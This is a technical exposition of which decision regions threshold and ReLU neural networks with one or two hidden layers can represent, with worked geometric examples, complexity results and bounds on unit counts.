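The quadrants look like XOR, which one hidden layer can compute, but XOR requires the right output at only four points. If (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are labeled 1, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are labeled 0, the strip |x − y| ≤ 1 classifies all four correctly. A strip is also enough for 0/1 inputs.

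Used as a network for the quadrants, this strip wrongly gives 1 at (0.4, −0.4) and 0 at (3, 1). When a network only has to fit four points, its hidden lines can go anywhere between them. To represent a region, it needs a hidden line along each side, and the contradiction comes from those lines. One hidden layer can fit any finite sample, so a perfect fit to data from the two quadrants does not show that the network can represent the quadrants themselves.

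### A side that flips

Cowan and Gibson (1990), in *On the decision regions of multilayer perceptrons*, constructed regions that two hidden layers can represent and one cannot. Aarts and colleagues proved a general test for any number of inputs. One hidden layer cannot represent a region if there are a hyperplane and two balls, each cut by the hyperplane, such that

- in one ball, the region is exactly the part on one side of the hyperplane, and
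- in the other ball, the region is exactly the part on the opposite side.

The proof is the same as for the quadrants. Two different hyperplanes meet in a set of lower dimension, so the part of the hyperplane inside a ball always has a point that no other hidden hyperplane passes through. A smaller ball around that point avoids the others. The jump in S across the hyperplane would then have to be both positive, because of one ball, and negative, because of the other. We say that such a hyperplane flips. Brightwell and colleagues call this pattern an XOR-situation.

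Flips occur in ordinary tasks, such as outputting 1 when x₁ is the middle one of three numbers x₁, x₂ and x₃. Near (0, 0, −1), x₃ is the smallest, so x₁ is in the middle when x₁ < x₂. Near (0, 0, 1), x₃ is the largest, so x₁ is in the middle when x₁ > x₂. The side of the plane x₁ = x₂ where the output is 1 flips between these two points, so one hidden layer cannot do the task. Aarts and colleagues give sorting as an example of a problem that fails their test, and warn that training a network with one hidden layer on such a problem is bound to give a poor result.

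The two parts of the hyperplane can be far apart. For example, the squares [0, 1]² and [1, 2] × [5, 6] do not touch, but both have a side on the line x = 1, with the first square to its left and the second to its right. Sliding the second square 0.1 to the right removes the flip, because the two squares then have no sides on the same line.

A region can pass this test and still be impossible to represent with one hidden layer. Aarts and colleagues drew one such region and proved separately that one hidden layer cannot represent it, but could not turn the proof into a general condition. Brightwell and colleagues list three further patterns that rule out one hidden layer, which they call the XOR-bow-tie, the XOR-at-infinity and the critical cycle. They credit the bow-tie proof to Patrick Zwietering's 1994 doctoral thesis, and the proofs for flips and the pattern at infinity to *A step towards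 the frontier* (Cosnard, Koiran and Paugam-Moisy, 1993).

### Opposite sectors around a point

Suppose several side lines meet at a point P. They divide a small disc around P into opposite pairs of sectors. One hidden layer cannot represent the region if both sectors of one pair are inside it and both sectors of another pair are outside it.

If v is very short, the points P + v and P − v lie on the same side of every hidden line that misses P. They lie on opposite sides of every hidden line through P, unless v runs along that line, so a hidden unit with that boundary outputs 1 at exactly one of them. The total S(P + v) + S(P − v) is therefore the same for every direction v that doesn't run along a hidden line. But the total must be at least 0 when v points into two opposite sectors inside the region, and negative when v points into two opposite sectors outside it, so one hidden layer cannot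 represent a region that has both at P.

For an example without flips, take the four lines y = 0, x = 0, y = x and y = −x. Let the region be two wedges with their tips at the origin:

- a wide wedge that runs counterclockwise from the direction (1, −1) to the direction (0, 1), and
- a narrow wedge that runs counterclockwise from (−1, 0) to (−1, −1).

Each of the four lines contains only one edge of a wedge, so the region cannot switch from one side of a line to the other. But (2, 1) and (−2, −1) are in the region, while (−1, 2) and (1, −2) are outside it. Scaling these points down towards the origin gives a contradiction, so one hidden layer cannot represent the region.

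Four lines are the fewest that can do this without a flip. k lines through P form k pairs of opposite sectors. If a pair entirely in the region is next to a pair entirely outside it, the line between them flips. With two or three lines, every pair is next to every other, so it takes at least four lines for mixed pairs, with one sector in the region and one outside, to separate the two.

Brightwell and colleagues also proved the converse for the plane. If the pattern is absent at P, one hidden layer can represent the part of the region near P, using only the side lines through P. If no output weights worked, Farkas' lemma would give each sector a nonnegative multiplier, with at least one positive. The multipliers inside the region would have the same total as those outside, both over all sectors and, for each hidden unit, over just the sectors where it outputs 1.

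Each unit outputs 1 on k consecutive sectors, which make up half a turn. Rotating this half turn past one line drops a sector and adds the opposite one, so the balance holds only if those two sectors have the same label and the same multiplier. The sectors with positive multipliers therefore form opposite pairs with matching labels. Since the multipliers for the two labels have equal totals, there must be a pair of each label, which is the forbidden pattern.

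### The same patterns with ReLU units

These obstructions belong to threshold units. A ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum when the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Schicho, Tewari and Warren (2025), in *Positivity sets of hinge functions*, studied the regions where a weighted sum of one hidden layer of ReLU units is positive. Two opposite quadrants are among them, because

|x + y| − |x − y| > 0

exactly when xy > 0. Each absolute value takes two ReLU units, one for a quantity and one for its negative, so four units are enough. A ReLU network's sum bends at a hidden line but doesn't jump, so nothing forces the same jump on both halves of a side.

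One hidden layer of three threshold units can represent, almost everywhere, the region made up of the wedges between 0° and 45°, 135° and 180°, and 225° and 315°. The wedges' sides lie on the lines y = 0, y = x and y = −x, so each hidden unit tests one line: u₁ tests y ≥ 0, u₂ tests y − x ≥ 0 and u₃ tests −x − y ≥ 0. The output unit tests u₁ − u₂ + u₃ − 0.5 ≥ 0.

Schicho and colleagues prove that one hidden ReLU layer cannot produce this fan. Near the tip, the sum S(v) must equal e·v, for some fixed vector e, plus a part that is the same at v and −v, so S(v) − S(−v) = 2e·v. Whenever v is in the fan, −v is outside it, so e·v is positive. But (2, 1), (−2, 1) and (0, −2) lie in the three wedges and add up to zero, so their three values of e·v would all be positive and yet add up to zero, which is impossible.

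### Opposite regions at infinity

If the inputs are unbounded, the same conflict can arise far from every crossing. For example, stretching the diagonal squares [0, 1]² and [3, 4]² into endless bars, one running left and the other right, gives the region where either x ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ y ≤ 1, or x ≥ 3 and 3 ≤ y ≤ 4. The conflict arises here even though no side line flips and no three side lines meet at a point.

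For a large number t, consider four points:

| Point | Position | Label |
|---|---|---|
| (−t, 0.5) | far left, low | 1 |
| (t, 3.5) | far right, high | 1 |
| (−t, 3.5) | far left, high | 0 |
| (t, 0.5) | far right, low | 0 |

When t is large enough, every non-horizontal hidden line separates the two left points from the two right points, so its unit outputs 1 at one point labelled 1 and one point labelled 0. A horizontal line either has all four points on one side or separates the low points from the high ones, so its unit also outputs 1 at equally many points of each label. The sum of S over the two points labelled 1 therefore equals its sum over the two points labelled 0, which is impossible.

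The general pattern consists of four unbounded cells, two labelled 1 and two labelled 0. Each side line either has all four cells on one side or separates the two 1 cells from each other and the two 0 cells from each other. Brightwell and colleagues proved that in the plane, far from the points where the lines cross, this is the only pattern that rules out a single hidden layer.

### The critical cycle

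Even if a region has none of these patterns, so that one hidden layer can represent it near every point and far from the origin, one hidden layer may still be unable to represent the whole region. The obstruction is then a chain of meeting points, each of which constrains two side lines.

A region made of six small triangles in three pairs shows how this happens. The two triangles in each pair touch at their tips and rest on the same side of a common line.

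| Tip | Other corners of the two triangles | Common line |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (2, 0), (2, 1) and (−2, 0), (−2, 1) | y = 0 |
| (0, 10) | (0, 12), (1, 12) and (0, 8), (1, 8) | x = 0 |
| (10, 0) | (8, 2), (9, 2) and (12, −2), (12, −1) | x + y = 10 |

Each common line also passes through the tip of another pair, where it runs outside both triangles. The line x = 0 passes through (0, 0), x + y = 10 through (0, 10), and y = 0 through (10, 0).

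The region has 15 side lines and borders each from only one side, so no line flips. At every tip, both triangles are on the same side of their common line, so the region does not contain two opposite sectors there. The region is bounded, so there is no conflict at infinity.

To prove that one hidden layer still fails, take twelve points. Let t be a small number and δ a much smaller one.

| Near | Points in the region | Points outside |
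|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (t, δ), (−t, δ) | (δ, t), (δ, −t) |
| (0, 10) | (δ, 10 + t), (δ, 10 − t) | (t + δ, 10 − t), (−t + δ, 10 + t) |
| (10, 0) | (10 + t + δ, −t), (10 − t + δ, t) | (10 + t, δ), (10 − t, δ) |

Near each tip, the two points in the region lie just off the pair's own common line, one on each side of the tip. The two points outside the region lie just off the other common line through that tip, again one on each side. One can check case by case that every hidden unit outputs 1 at as many points in the region as outside it.

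- A hidden line that misses a tip has all four points near that tip on the same side if t is small enough. Its unit adds equally to both groups.
- A hidden line through a tip that is not one of the three common lines separates the two points in the region from each other, and also the two points outside. Its unit outputs 1 at one of each.
- The line x = 0 has one point of the region and both outside points on its right near (0, 0). Near (0, 10) it has both points of the region and one outside point on its right. All four points near (10, 0) are on its right as well. That makes five in the region and five outside.
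- The line y = 0 also has five of each above it, and x + y = 10 has three of each above it.

S therefore has the same total over the six points in the region as over the six points outside it. But the first total is at least 0 and the second is negative, so no network with one hidden layer can represent the six triangles.

The name comes from reading the inequalities one tip at a time. Let D₁, D₂ and D₃ be the jumps in S on crossing y = 0 upwards, x = 0 to the right, and x + y = 10 away from the origin. The four points near (0, 0) give D₁ > D₂, because the other terms cancel. Those near (0, 10) give D₂ > D₃, and those near (10, 0) give D₃ > D₁.

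Brightwell and colleagues use a graph to define the critical cycle. Each node is a pair of cells that have the same label and touch a side line on the same side, one just before a meeting point and one just after it. One kind of edge joins nodes at the same meeting point if their labels differ. The other joins nodes on the same line if they differ in either label or side, but not both. A critical cycle is a closed path that alternates between the two kinds of edge. It can pass through more than three meeting points, and the proof holds in any number of dimensions.

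### What is known in the plane

Gibson proved in 1996, as Brightwell and colleagues restate the result, that a network with one hidden layer can represent any region without flips if the inputs are bounded and no three side lines meet at a point. Since a flip always rules out one hidden layer, checking for flips is a complete test in these cases. For example, no network with one hidden layer can represent the two endless bars on the whole plane, but one can for inputs between −100 and 100. Gibson's proof uses the fact that one hidden layer can approximate functions.

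Brightwell and colleagues conjectured that the four patterns are the only obstructions in the plane even without Gibson's restrictions. Their evidence is that opposite sectors and opposite regions at infinity are the only local obstructions, and that the critical cycle accounts for the conflicts they had found between distant places. In *Multilayer neural networks and polyhedral dichotomies* (1998), Kenyon and Paugam-Moisy gave further results on which plane regions need two hidden layers, and described the question as far more intricate than computing Boolean functions. For ReLU units, Schicho and colleagues completely characterise the plane regions made of wedges with a common tip, but expect that a general characterisation may be hard.

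Finding any of the four patterns proves that one hidden layer is not enough. If none is present and Gibson's conditions hold, one hidden layer is enough. If the conditions don't hold, proving that it is enough requires constructing a network with one hidden layer that represents the region.

### Why three dimensions are harder

In three dimensions, two planes can each pass the test for flips and still produce a conflict along the line where they meet. Brightwell and colleagues report that Gibson found an example.

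One region of this kind contains the points with x ≥ 0 when the third input, z, is at least 1, those with y ≥ 0 when z ≤ −1, and no points when −1 < z < 1. Its boundary planes are x = 0, y = 0, z = 1 and z = −1, and none of them flips. The planes x = 0 and y = 0 meet in the z-axis.

Compare the points (δ, −δ, z) and (−δ, δ, z) for δ > 0. At z = 2 only the first is in the region, so S must be larger there. At z = −2 S must be larger at the second. But if δ is small enough, the only hidden planes that separate the two points are those containing the whole z-axis, and each of these contributes the same difference in S at both heights. The total difference is therefore the same at both heights, so it cannot be positive at one and negative at the other. If another hidden plane crosses the axis exactly at z = 2 or −2, the same argument works at slightly different heights.

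The argument still holds if we cut the region off at the faces of a large cube. This gives a bounded region with no flips and no four boundary planes through one point, so Gibson's theorem does not extend to three dimensions in the obvious way.

The local analysis also gets harder above two dimensions. In the plane, the sectors around a point form a ring, and every unit outputs 1 on half of it, which makes the proof with Farkas' lemma short. The cells around a point in space have no such order. Brightwell and colleagues found it difficult even to propose a conjecture for higher dimensions.

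### How hard the question is for a computer

Mayoraz studied two versions of the question in 1996. In both, the input is a list of half-spaces and a description of the region as a union of intersections of those half-spaces.

| Hidden units | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Free to use any hyperplane | Does any network with one hidden layer represent the region? | NP-hard |
| Restricted to the listed hyperplanes | Is there such a network whose hidden units all come from the list? | co-NP-complete |

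So neither version has a known method that is fast on every region when the number of inputs can grow. The restricted version is in co-NP because a negative answer has a short proof. With h hyperplanes, each cell's code is a point in h dimensions, so by Kirchberger's theorem some set of at most h + 2 cells is enough to show that no output weights work.

One construction proves that both versions are hard. It starts from the co-NP-complete problem of deciding whether a logical formula in n variables, with n at least 2, is always true. We build a region in n dimensions from the formula as follows.

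- Points where every coordinate is at most −1 are outside the region.
- Points where some coordinates, but not all, are at most −1 are in the region.
- At the remaining points, the formula decides. Its i-th variable is true when xᵢ ≥ 1.

If the formula is always true, the region is everything except one convex piece, and a network with one hidden layer and units on the listed hyperplanes represents it. If the formula is false for some assignment in which the j-th variable is false, the hyperplane xⱼ = −1 flips. If it is false only when all the variables are true, the outside of the region consists of two opposite corners of the space, and there is a conflict at infinity. In the last two cases, no network with one hidden layer can represent the region, whatever hyperplanes it uses. A method for deciding whether one hidden layer can represent the region would therefore also decide whether the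 formula is always true.

Mayoraz showed that even the test for flips is NP-complete in general, because it amounts to checking whether each input of a Boolean function pushes the output in only one direction. A later paper, *On the Complexity of Recognizing Regions Computable by Two-Layered Perceptrons*, confirms that the problem is NP-hard for the whole class and for most of the subclasses it considers.

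The restricted version becomes easy when the number of inputs is fixed. The number of cells then grows only polynomially with the number of hyperplanes (quadratically in the plane), so an algorithm can list all the cells and solve one linear program. This argument doesn't extend to freely chosen hidden units, because it doesn't limit how many extra hyperplanes a network may need.

### A procedure

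The steps below are for a region in the plane. With more inputs, a flip or a conflict at a point still proves that one hidden layer is not enough, and the linear program works the same way.

1. **List the side lines.** Write the region as a union of flat-sided pieces and keep each line only if the label changes somewhere along it. Merge different equations for the same line, such as x + y = 1 and 2x + 2y = 2, since a flip can otherwise go unnoticed.
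2. **Look for a flip.** For every edge of the region, note on which side of its line the region lies. If one line has both answers, stop and use two hidden layers.
3. **Check the meeting points.** If there are no flips, only points where at least four side lines meet can have opposite sectors in conflict. Go around each of them and compare the labels of opposite sectors. If the inputs are unbounded, do the same for the unbounded cells.
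4. **Solve the linear program over cell codes.** Use the program for a single unit, with each cell's code as a data point and the cell's label as its label. If the largest t is positive, the solver has found the output weights, and one hidden layer with one unit per side line is enough.
5. **If t is 0, add lines.** The multipliers pick out cells where the average code is the same for both labels. A new line can help only if it breaks this balance. Add one that does, and solve again.

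Step 4 requires one point from every cell. If at least two of the lines are not parallel, every cell has a corner where lines cross, so a program can find these points by taking one point in each sector around each crossing, very close to the crossing.

For the diagonal squares [0, 1]² and [3, 4]², step 1 gives eight lines. The region is to the right of its edges on x = 0 and x = 3 and to the left of its edges on x = 1 and x = 4. The same pattern holds in y, so the region doesn't switch sides along any line. Only two lines meet at any crossing, and the region is bounded, so step 3 gives no obstacle either.

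The eight lines make 25 cells, and the linear program returns t = 0. Multipliers of 1/4 on each of four cells prove that these lines are not enough. The cells containing (0.5, 0.5) and (3.5, 3.5) are in the region, and those containing (0.5, 3.5) and (3.5, 0.5) are outside it.

Adding a unit with a vertical or horizontal boundary leaves this balance intact. The unit x − y + 1.5 ≥ 0 breaks it, because it outputs 1 at both cells in the region but at only one of those outside. With this ninth unit, the largest t is at least 0.25, because the nine-unit network from the previous section reaches that value if we halve its weights and adjust its bias.

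Steps 4 and 5 are not guaranteed to stop repeating. For example, a region with a critical cycle passes steps 2 and 3, but t stays at 0 whatever lines are added. If the cells with positive multipliers stay clustered around the same few meeting points after several lines have been added, a critical cycle may be the cause. Writing down the inequalities between the jumps at those points will show whether they form a cycle.

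## Building any polyhedral region with two hidden layers

A threshold network with two hidden layers can represent every polyhedral region, including those that flips, opposite sectors, conflicts at infinity or critical cycles make impossible with one hidden layer. The weights follow directly from a list of the region's convex pieces.

### Half-spaces, then AND, then OR

1. Cut the region into finitely many convex pieces, each an intersection of half-spaces. The pieces may overlap.
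2. In the first hidden layer, put one unit on each hyperplane that bounds a piece.
3. In the second hidden layer, put one unit for each piece. It computes AND, so it outputs 1 when all the piece's conditions hold.
4. Let the output unit compute OR.

Two pieces on opposite sides of a hyperplane can share its unit, because one can require the unit to be 1 and the other can require it to be 0. If a piece needs r first-layer units to be 1 and some others to be 0, its second-layer unit outputs 1 where

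(sum of the units that must be 1) − (sum of the units that must be 0) − r + 0.5 ≥ 0.

The left side is 0.5 when every condition holds and at most −0.5 when any fails. With k pieces, the output unit is 1 exactly when v₁ + … + v_k − 0.5 ≥ 0, where v₁, …, v_k are the second layer's outputs. This happens exactly when at least one v is 1, meaning that the input belongs to at least one piece and therefore to the region.

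Reed and Marks credit this construction to Lippmann's 1987 article. Brightwell and colleagues give a shorter argument from logic. The first layer turns an input into a code, so the later layers only have to compute a Boolean function of that code, and every Boolean function is an OR of ANDs. In this version each piece is a single cell with its own second-layer unit. This always works, but merging cells into larger convex pieces takes fewer units.

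### Two opposite quadrants

The first and third quadrants defeat one hidden layer because their sides flip. Two units in each hidden layer are enough. Let u₁ be 1 where x ≥ 0 and u₂ be 1 where y ≥ 0. The rest of the network is

- v₁: u₁ + u₂ − 1.5 ≥ 0 (first quadrant),
- v₂: −u₁ − u₂ + 0.5 ≥ 0 (third quadrant),
- output: v₁ + v₂ − 0.5 ≥ 0.

| Point | u₁ | u₂ | v₁ | v₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
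| (2, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 2) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−2, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −2) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second hidden layer maps both unwanted quadrants to (0, 0) and the other two to (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a line separates (0, 0) from the other two points. No smaller network works, because each boundary line needs its own first-layer unit, and a network with one unit in the second layer could represent only what a network with one hidden layer can.

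Weenink writes XOR both as an OR of ANDs and as an AND of ORs, and the union of the first and third quadrants can also be written either way. For the AND of ORs, the second-layer units test u₁ − u₂ + 0.5 ≥ 0 and u₂ − u₁ + 0.5 ≥ 0. The first inequality fails only in the second quadrant and the other only in the fourth, so the output unit computes their AND.

### Cutting an L-shape

Take the L left when [1, 2]² is removed from [0, 2]². It is the union of a bottom bar, where 0 ≤ x ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ y < 1, and a left bar, where 0 ≤ x < 1 and 0 ≤ y ≤ 2. The first hidden layer has six units:

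| Unit | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | u₄ | u₅ | u₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs 1 where | x ≥ 0 | x ≤ 2 | y ≥ 0 | y ≤ 2 | x ≥ 1 | y ≥ 1 |

The second layer has one unit for each bar:

- bottom bar: u₁ + u₂ + u₃ − u₆ − 2.5 ≥ 0,
- left bar: u₁ + u₃ + u₄ − u₅ − 2.5 ≥ 0.

At (1.5, 0.5) the two sums are 0.5 and −0.5, so the OR outputs 1. At (1.5, 1.5), in the missing corner, both sums are −0.5, so the OR outputs 0.

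A straight cut from (0, 0) to the inner corner (1, 1) divides the L into two trapezoids instead. That cut needs a seventh first-layer unit, u₇, which outputs 1 where x − y ≥ 0. The second-layer units are then

- lower trapezoid: u₂ + u₃ + u₇ − u₆ − 2.5 ≥ 0,
- upper trapezoid: u₁ + u₄ − u₅ − u₇ − 1.5 ≥ 0.

| Pieces | First layer | Second layer | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two overlapping bars | 6 | 2 | 8 |
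| Three unit squares, one per cell | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Two trapezoids | 7 | 2 | 9 |

A cut adds one unit to the first layer unless it runs along the line of an existing side. Each piece takes one unit in the second layer. Pieces can overlap without adding units, so it is best to make each piece as large as the region allows.

Two pieces that meet along a cut leave a gap if neither includes the cut. For example, if both trapezoids exclude the diagonal, the network outputs 0 at (0.5, 0.5), in the middle of the L. Testing one point on every cut will find this error.

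### Fewer units in the second layer

A unit in the second hidden layer can represent any region that a network with one hidden layer can, so it is not limited to computing AND. Cabrelli and colleagues point out that one such unit can represent a nested difference of convex regions.

The square rings [0, 3]² without [1, 2]² and [3, 6]² without [4, 5]² touch at (3, 3). Their union lies to the left of the line x = 3 below that point and to the right of it above, so one hidden layer is not enough. Each ring contains four points just outside the middles of the four sides of its hole. The segment between any two of these points passes through the hole, so each ring needs at least four convex pieces. The AND-OR recipe therefore needs 16 first-layer units and eight second-layer units.

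Representing each ring as a nested difference reduces the second layer to two units. One is the ring unit from earlier, 4Σa − Σb − 13 ≥ 0, and the other applies the same weights to the eight conditions for the second ring. The total falls from 24 hidden units to 18.

Building the complement of a region can also help. For the plane with two separate square holes, the second layer can have one unit for each hole, and the output unit −v₁ − v₂ + 0.5 ≥ 0 then fires everywhere outside the holes. Ten hidden units are enough, eight for the sides of the squares and two for the holes, whereas cutting the region into convex pieces would take at least four second-layer units instead of two.

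### Why a third hidden layer adds no regions

This construction can represent every polyhedral region, and no threshold network of any depth can represent any other kind. Later layers depend on the input only through the first layer's outputs, so every decision region is a union of cells. Each cell is an intersection of half-spaces, closed for the units that output 1 and open for those that output 0, so the region is polyhedral even at its boundary points.

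Khalife and colleagues show, one layer at a time, that no layer after the first can add a boundary, because a unit's output in these layers can change only where the output of some unit in the previous layer changes.

Aarts and colleagues state that threshold networks with two or more hidden layers can exactly represent finite unions of finite intersections of open or closed half-spaces, and no other regions. "Arbitrary" in the common rule that two hidden layers can represent arbitrary regions therefore means polyhedral. Adding more layers can reduce the number of units needed for some regions, but it doesn't make any new regions possible.

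Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a numerical bound in *On the expressivity of deep Heaviside networks*, where "Heaviside" is another name for the threshold function. If the first hidden layer has p₁ units, any straight line through the input space splits into at most p₁ + 1 stretches on which the output is constant, whatever the depth and the later widths. With nine first-layer units, for example, the output can change at most nine times along a line.

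This also limits networks with a linear output. If a continuous function on the unit cube has minimum 0 and maximum 1, any such network that approximates it has an error of at least 1/(2(p₁ + 1)) at some point. With nine first-layer units (p₁ = 9), this bound is 1/20, and adding more layers doesn't lower it.

The proof assumes that each layer receives only the outputs of the layer before it. A skip connection, which passes the raw inputs to a later layer, breaks that assumption. Suppose h is 1 where x + y − 1.5 ≥ 0, and the output unit receives x and y as well as h:

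x + y − 2h − 0.5 ≥ 0.

The region consists of the strip 0.5 ≤ x + y < 1.5 and the half-plane x + y ≥ 2.5. It has three boundary lines, although the network has only one hidden unit. The region is still polyhedral because, for each value of h, the output unit's condition defines a half-plane. Weenink includes XOR networks with this wiring.

### Functions with more than two values

A network sometimes has to output a number for each piece of the input space, such as a class label or a price, instead of 0 or 1. Khalife and colleagues determine which of these functions a threshold network with a linear output can represent.

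They call a function piecewise constant if finitely many closed polyhedra cover the input space, fit together face to face, and give a constant value inside each one. The function may take other values on the sides, edges and corners, as long as it is constant within each of them. Their theorem has three parts:

- Two hidden layers can represent every piecewise constant function, and further layers add none.
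- With one input, one hidden layer is enough.
- With two or more inputs, one hidden layer is not enough for some of these functions.

To prove the first part, we count the polyhedra and all their sides, edges and corners as faces. Each face with its boundary removed is an intersection of open and closed half-spaces, so one second-layer unit can output 1 on it and 0 elsewhere. These sets fill the space without overlapping, so exactly one second-layer unit outputs 1 at any input. That unit's output weight is the function's value at that input.

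Khalife and colleagues instead remove the boundaries by addition and subtraction. For the open unit square, they would take the closed square, subtract its four closed sides, and add back the four corners, which were each subtracted twice.

With one input, a hidden unit's boundary is a single point, so each jump can have its own unit. For example, the function that is 0 for x < 1, 2 for 1 ≤ x ≤ 3 and 5 for x > 3 is

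2[x ≥ 1] − 3[x ≤ 3] + 3.

For a function of one variable, each point where the function jumps needs at most two hidden units, one for the change on reaching the point and one for the change on leaving it. This method does not work in the plane, because a unit's boundary there is a whole line.

### How many units the theorem guarantees

Khalife and colleagues prove two upper limits on the number of hidden units in both layers together.

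Two hidden layers with 3F units in total are enough to represent a polyhedral region exactly, where F is the number of faces of all dimensions in the smallest suitable division of the space. There are at most F hyperplanes, and each needs at most two first-layer units, one for each direction. The second layer needs at most one unit per face.

For a match almost everywhere, p(p + 1)/2 + 1 units are enough, where p ≥ 2 is the number of full-dimensional pieces. Any two pieces share at most one side, so the first layer needs at most p(p − 1)/2 units, one for each hyperplane. The second layer has p units. To reverse half-spaces, Khalife and colleagues add one unit that always outputs 1, but a bias can do this instead.

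The unit square shows how loose the limits are. A face-to-face division of the plane must also divide the region outside the square, and the smallest such division does this with a ray running diagonally outwards from each corner. It has five pieces, eight sides (four of them rays) and four corners, so p = 5 and F = 17.

| Network for the unit square, linear output | Hidden units |
|---|---|
| Exact limit, 3F | 51 |
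| Almost-everywhere limit, p(p + 1)/2 + 1 | 16 |
| AND unit on the four side lines | 5 |

Most of the guaranteed units handle the outside, where the value is 0 and the output doesn't need them. But for some functions the exact limit is within a constant factor of the number of units needed. A function with a different value on each of m parallel strips has 2m − 1 faces, and any network needs a first-layer unit for each of the m − 1 boundaries.

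The gap between the two limits grows with the number of inputs. In terms of p, the exact limit is 3(ep/(n + 1))ⁿ⁺¹ units for p ≥ n + 1, where e is about 2.718. For p = 100 pieces and n = 10 inputs, the exact limit is about 6 × 10¹⁵ units, while the almost-everywhere limit is 5,051. The exact limit is larger because it includes faces of every dimension.

### Why the square seems to need two hidden layers

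Khalife and colleagues use the indicator function of the unit square to prove that one hidden layer is not always enough. Their networks have a linear output, so the unit that computes the AND counts as a second hidden layer. With a threshold output, the output unit can compute the AND itself, so one hidden layer represents the square exactly.

| Output unit | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer |
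|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 4 | none |
| Linear | 4 | 1 |

The same difference affects other published counts. Kong and colleagues say that a box in n dimensions needs two hidden layers, with 2n units for the sides and one for AND. *Regularization of Nonlinear Inverse Problems* (2025) describes a triangle network, with three half-plane units followed by a threshold unit, as having two hidden layers. If the final threshold unit is the output unit, both networks need only one hidden layer.

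A network with one hidden layer and a linear output can't represent any bounded region in the plane, by the same argument about equal jumps that rules out the square. The line through each side would have to be a boundary of the region along its whole length, with the region always on the same side, and no bounded region has such sides.

A few unbounded regions pass, including the fan of three wedges from the previous section. Its sum u₁ − u₂ + u₃ is already 1 in the wedges and 0 between them, so it needs no threshold.

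A linear output also changes the two-hidden-layer construction, because it adds the pieces instead of computing their OR. In the L-shape, the two bars overlap in a unit square, where their sum is 2. Restricting the left bar to y ≥ 1 removes the overlap. That bar's second-layer unit becomes u₁ + u₄ + u₆ − u₅ − 2.5 ≥ 0, and the network still has eight hidden units.

### What the boundary costs

A unit and its reversal both output 1 on their shared hyperplane, so the unit groups the hyperplane's points with one side and the reversal groups them with the other. One unit per hyperplane is enough to match the region exactly if all the points on each hyperplane belong with the same side. Otherwise, the network may need both units.

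The region xy ≥ 0, which contains both axes, needs units for both closed half-planes bounded by each axis. On the line x = 0, points on the upper half have the same label as those just to the right, and points on the lower half have the same label as those just to the left. The 2 + 2 network above wrongly outputs 0 at (−1, 0), which belongs to the region. Adding u₃ for −x ≥ 0 and u₄ for −y ≥ 0, and replacing v₂ with u₃ + u₄ − 1.5 ≥ 0, makes the network exact, with four units in the first layer and two in the second.

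Boundary points can also change the number of layers. Take all points with y > 0 together with the points (x, 0) where x ≥ 0. One unit is correct almost everywhere, but an exact match takes a hidden layer with three units:

2[y ≥ 0] − [−y ≥ 0] + [x ≥ 0] − 2 ≥ 0.

The sum is at least 0 above the axis and at most −2 below it. On the axis it is 0 where x ≥ 0 and −1 where x < 0.

In other cases one hidden layer fails only because of which boundary points belong to the region. One example is the half-plane y < 0 with its points on the vertical axis removed and the part of that axis where y > 0 added. This region differs from a half-plane only on a line, so one unit is correct almost everywhere. But moving onto the vertical axis from the left enters the region when y > 0 and leaves it when y < 0. The jump argument for flips also applies to this move, so representing the region exactly requires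 two hidden layers.

With a = [x ≥ 0], b = [−x ≥ 0], c = [y ≥ 0] and d = [−y ≥ 0], the three pieces are

- the upper half of the axis: a + b − d − 1.5 ≥ 0,
- the lower left quadrant: −a − c + 0.5 ≥ 0,
- the lower right quadrant: −b − c + 0.5 ≥ 0.

The exact network has seven hidden units, while the almost-everywhere version has none.

These costs are usually avoidable. For inputs that vary continuously, a match almost everywhere is enough. For whole-number inputs, moving a boundary often solves the problem. For example, x ≥ 1 and x ≥ 0.5 agree on every whole number, and no whole-number input lies on the line x = 0.5. Moving the boundaries does not save units for xy ≥ 0, because inputs with x = 0 have to count as being on both sides. The recipe then needs the lines x = −0.5 and x = 0.5, and two more for y, so the first layer still has four units.

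## Choosing the width of the first layer

Every side of a decision region lies along a first-layer hyperplane, so the first layer needs at least one unit for each boundary hyperplane. The squares [0, 1]² and [3, 4]² together need eight first-layer units, and the six triangles of the critical cycle need 15. Adding more layers cannot reduce either number.

With two hidden layers, one first-layer unit per boundary hyperplane is also enough for a match almost everywhere.

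### Bounded regions need n + 1 units

A network whose first layer has n units or fewer cannot represent a bounded region in n dimensions, whatever its depth. This is because, from any point, we can move forever in some direction without changing the output of any first-layer unit.

- If there are fewer than n units, or if one unit's weights are a weighted sum of the others', some nonzero v is perpendicular to all the weight vectors. Moving along v leaves every unit's sum unchanged.
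- Otherwise there are exactly n units, and their hyperplanes meet in a single point p. Let v = x − p. At x + tv, every sum is 1 + t times its value at x, so no sum changes sign. If x is p itself, every sum is 0 and every output is 1, and a v with w·v = 1 for every unit keeps the outputs at 1.

So the cell that contains x also contains a whole ray starting at x. Every cell is therefore unbounded, and so is every piece of the decision region and every hole in it. Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018) give a short proof of the same kind in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* and call the fact well known.

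For example, two units in the plane could test x + y − 3 ≥ 0 and x − y − 1 ≥ 0. Their lines cross at (2, 1). Both sums are 1 at (3, 1) and 101 at (103, 1), which is farther from the crossing.

With n inputs, n + 1 units in the first layer are enough to enclose a bounded region. For example, the n conditions xᵢ ≥ 0 and the condition x₁ + … + xₙ ≤ 1 enclose a triangle in the plane, a tetrahedron in space and a similar shape in any dimension.

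The rule matters most when there are many inputs. A greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so a bounded region needs at least 785 first-layer units. Pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1, so the images lie in a box whose walls can serve as some of the region's sides. But if the region must not touch the walls, it still needs at least 785 units, because with fewer, a ray from any point in the region could reach a wall without leaving the region.

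### How many cells the first layer makes

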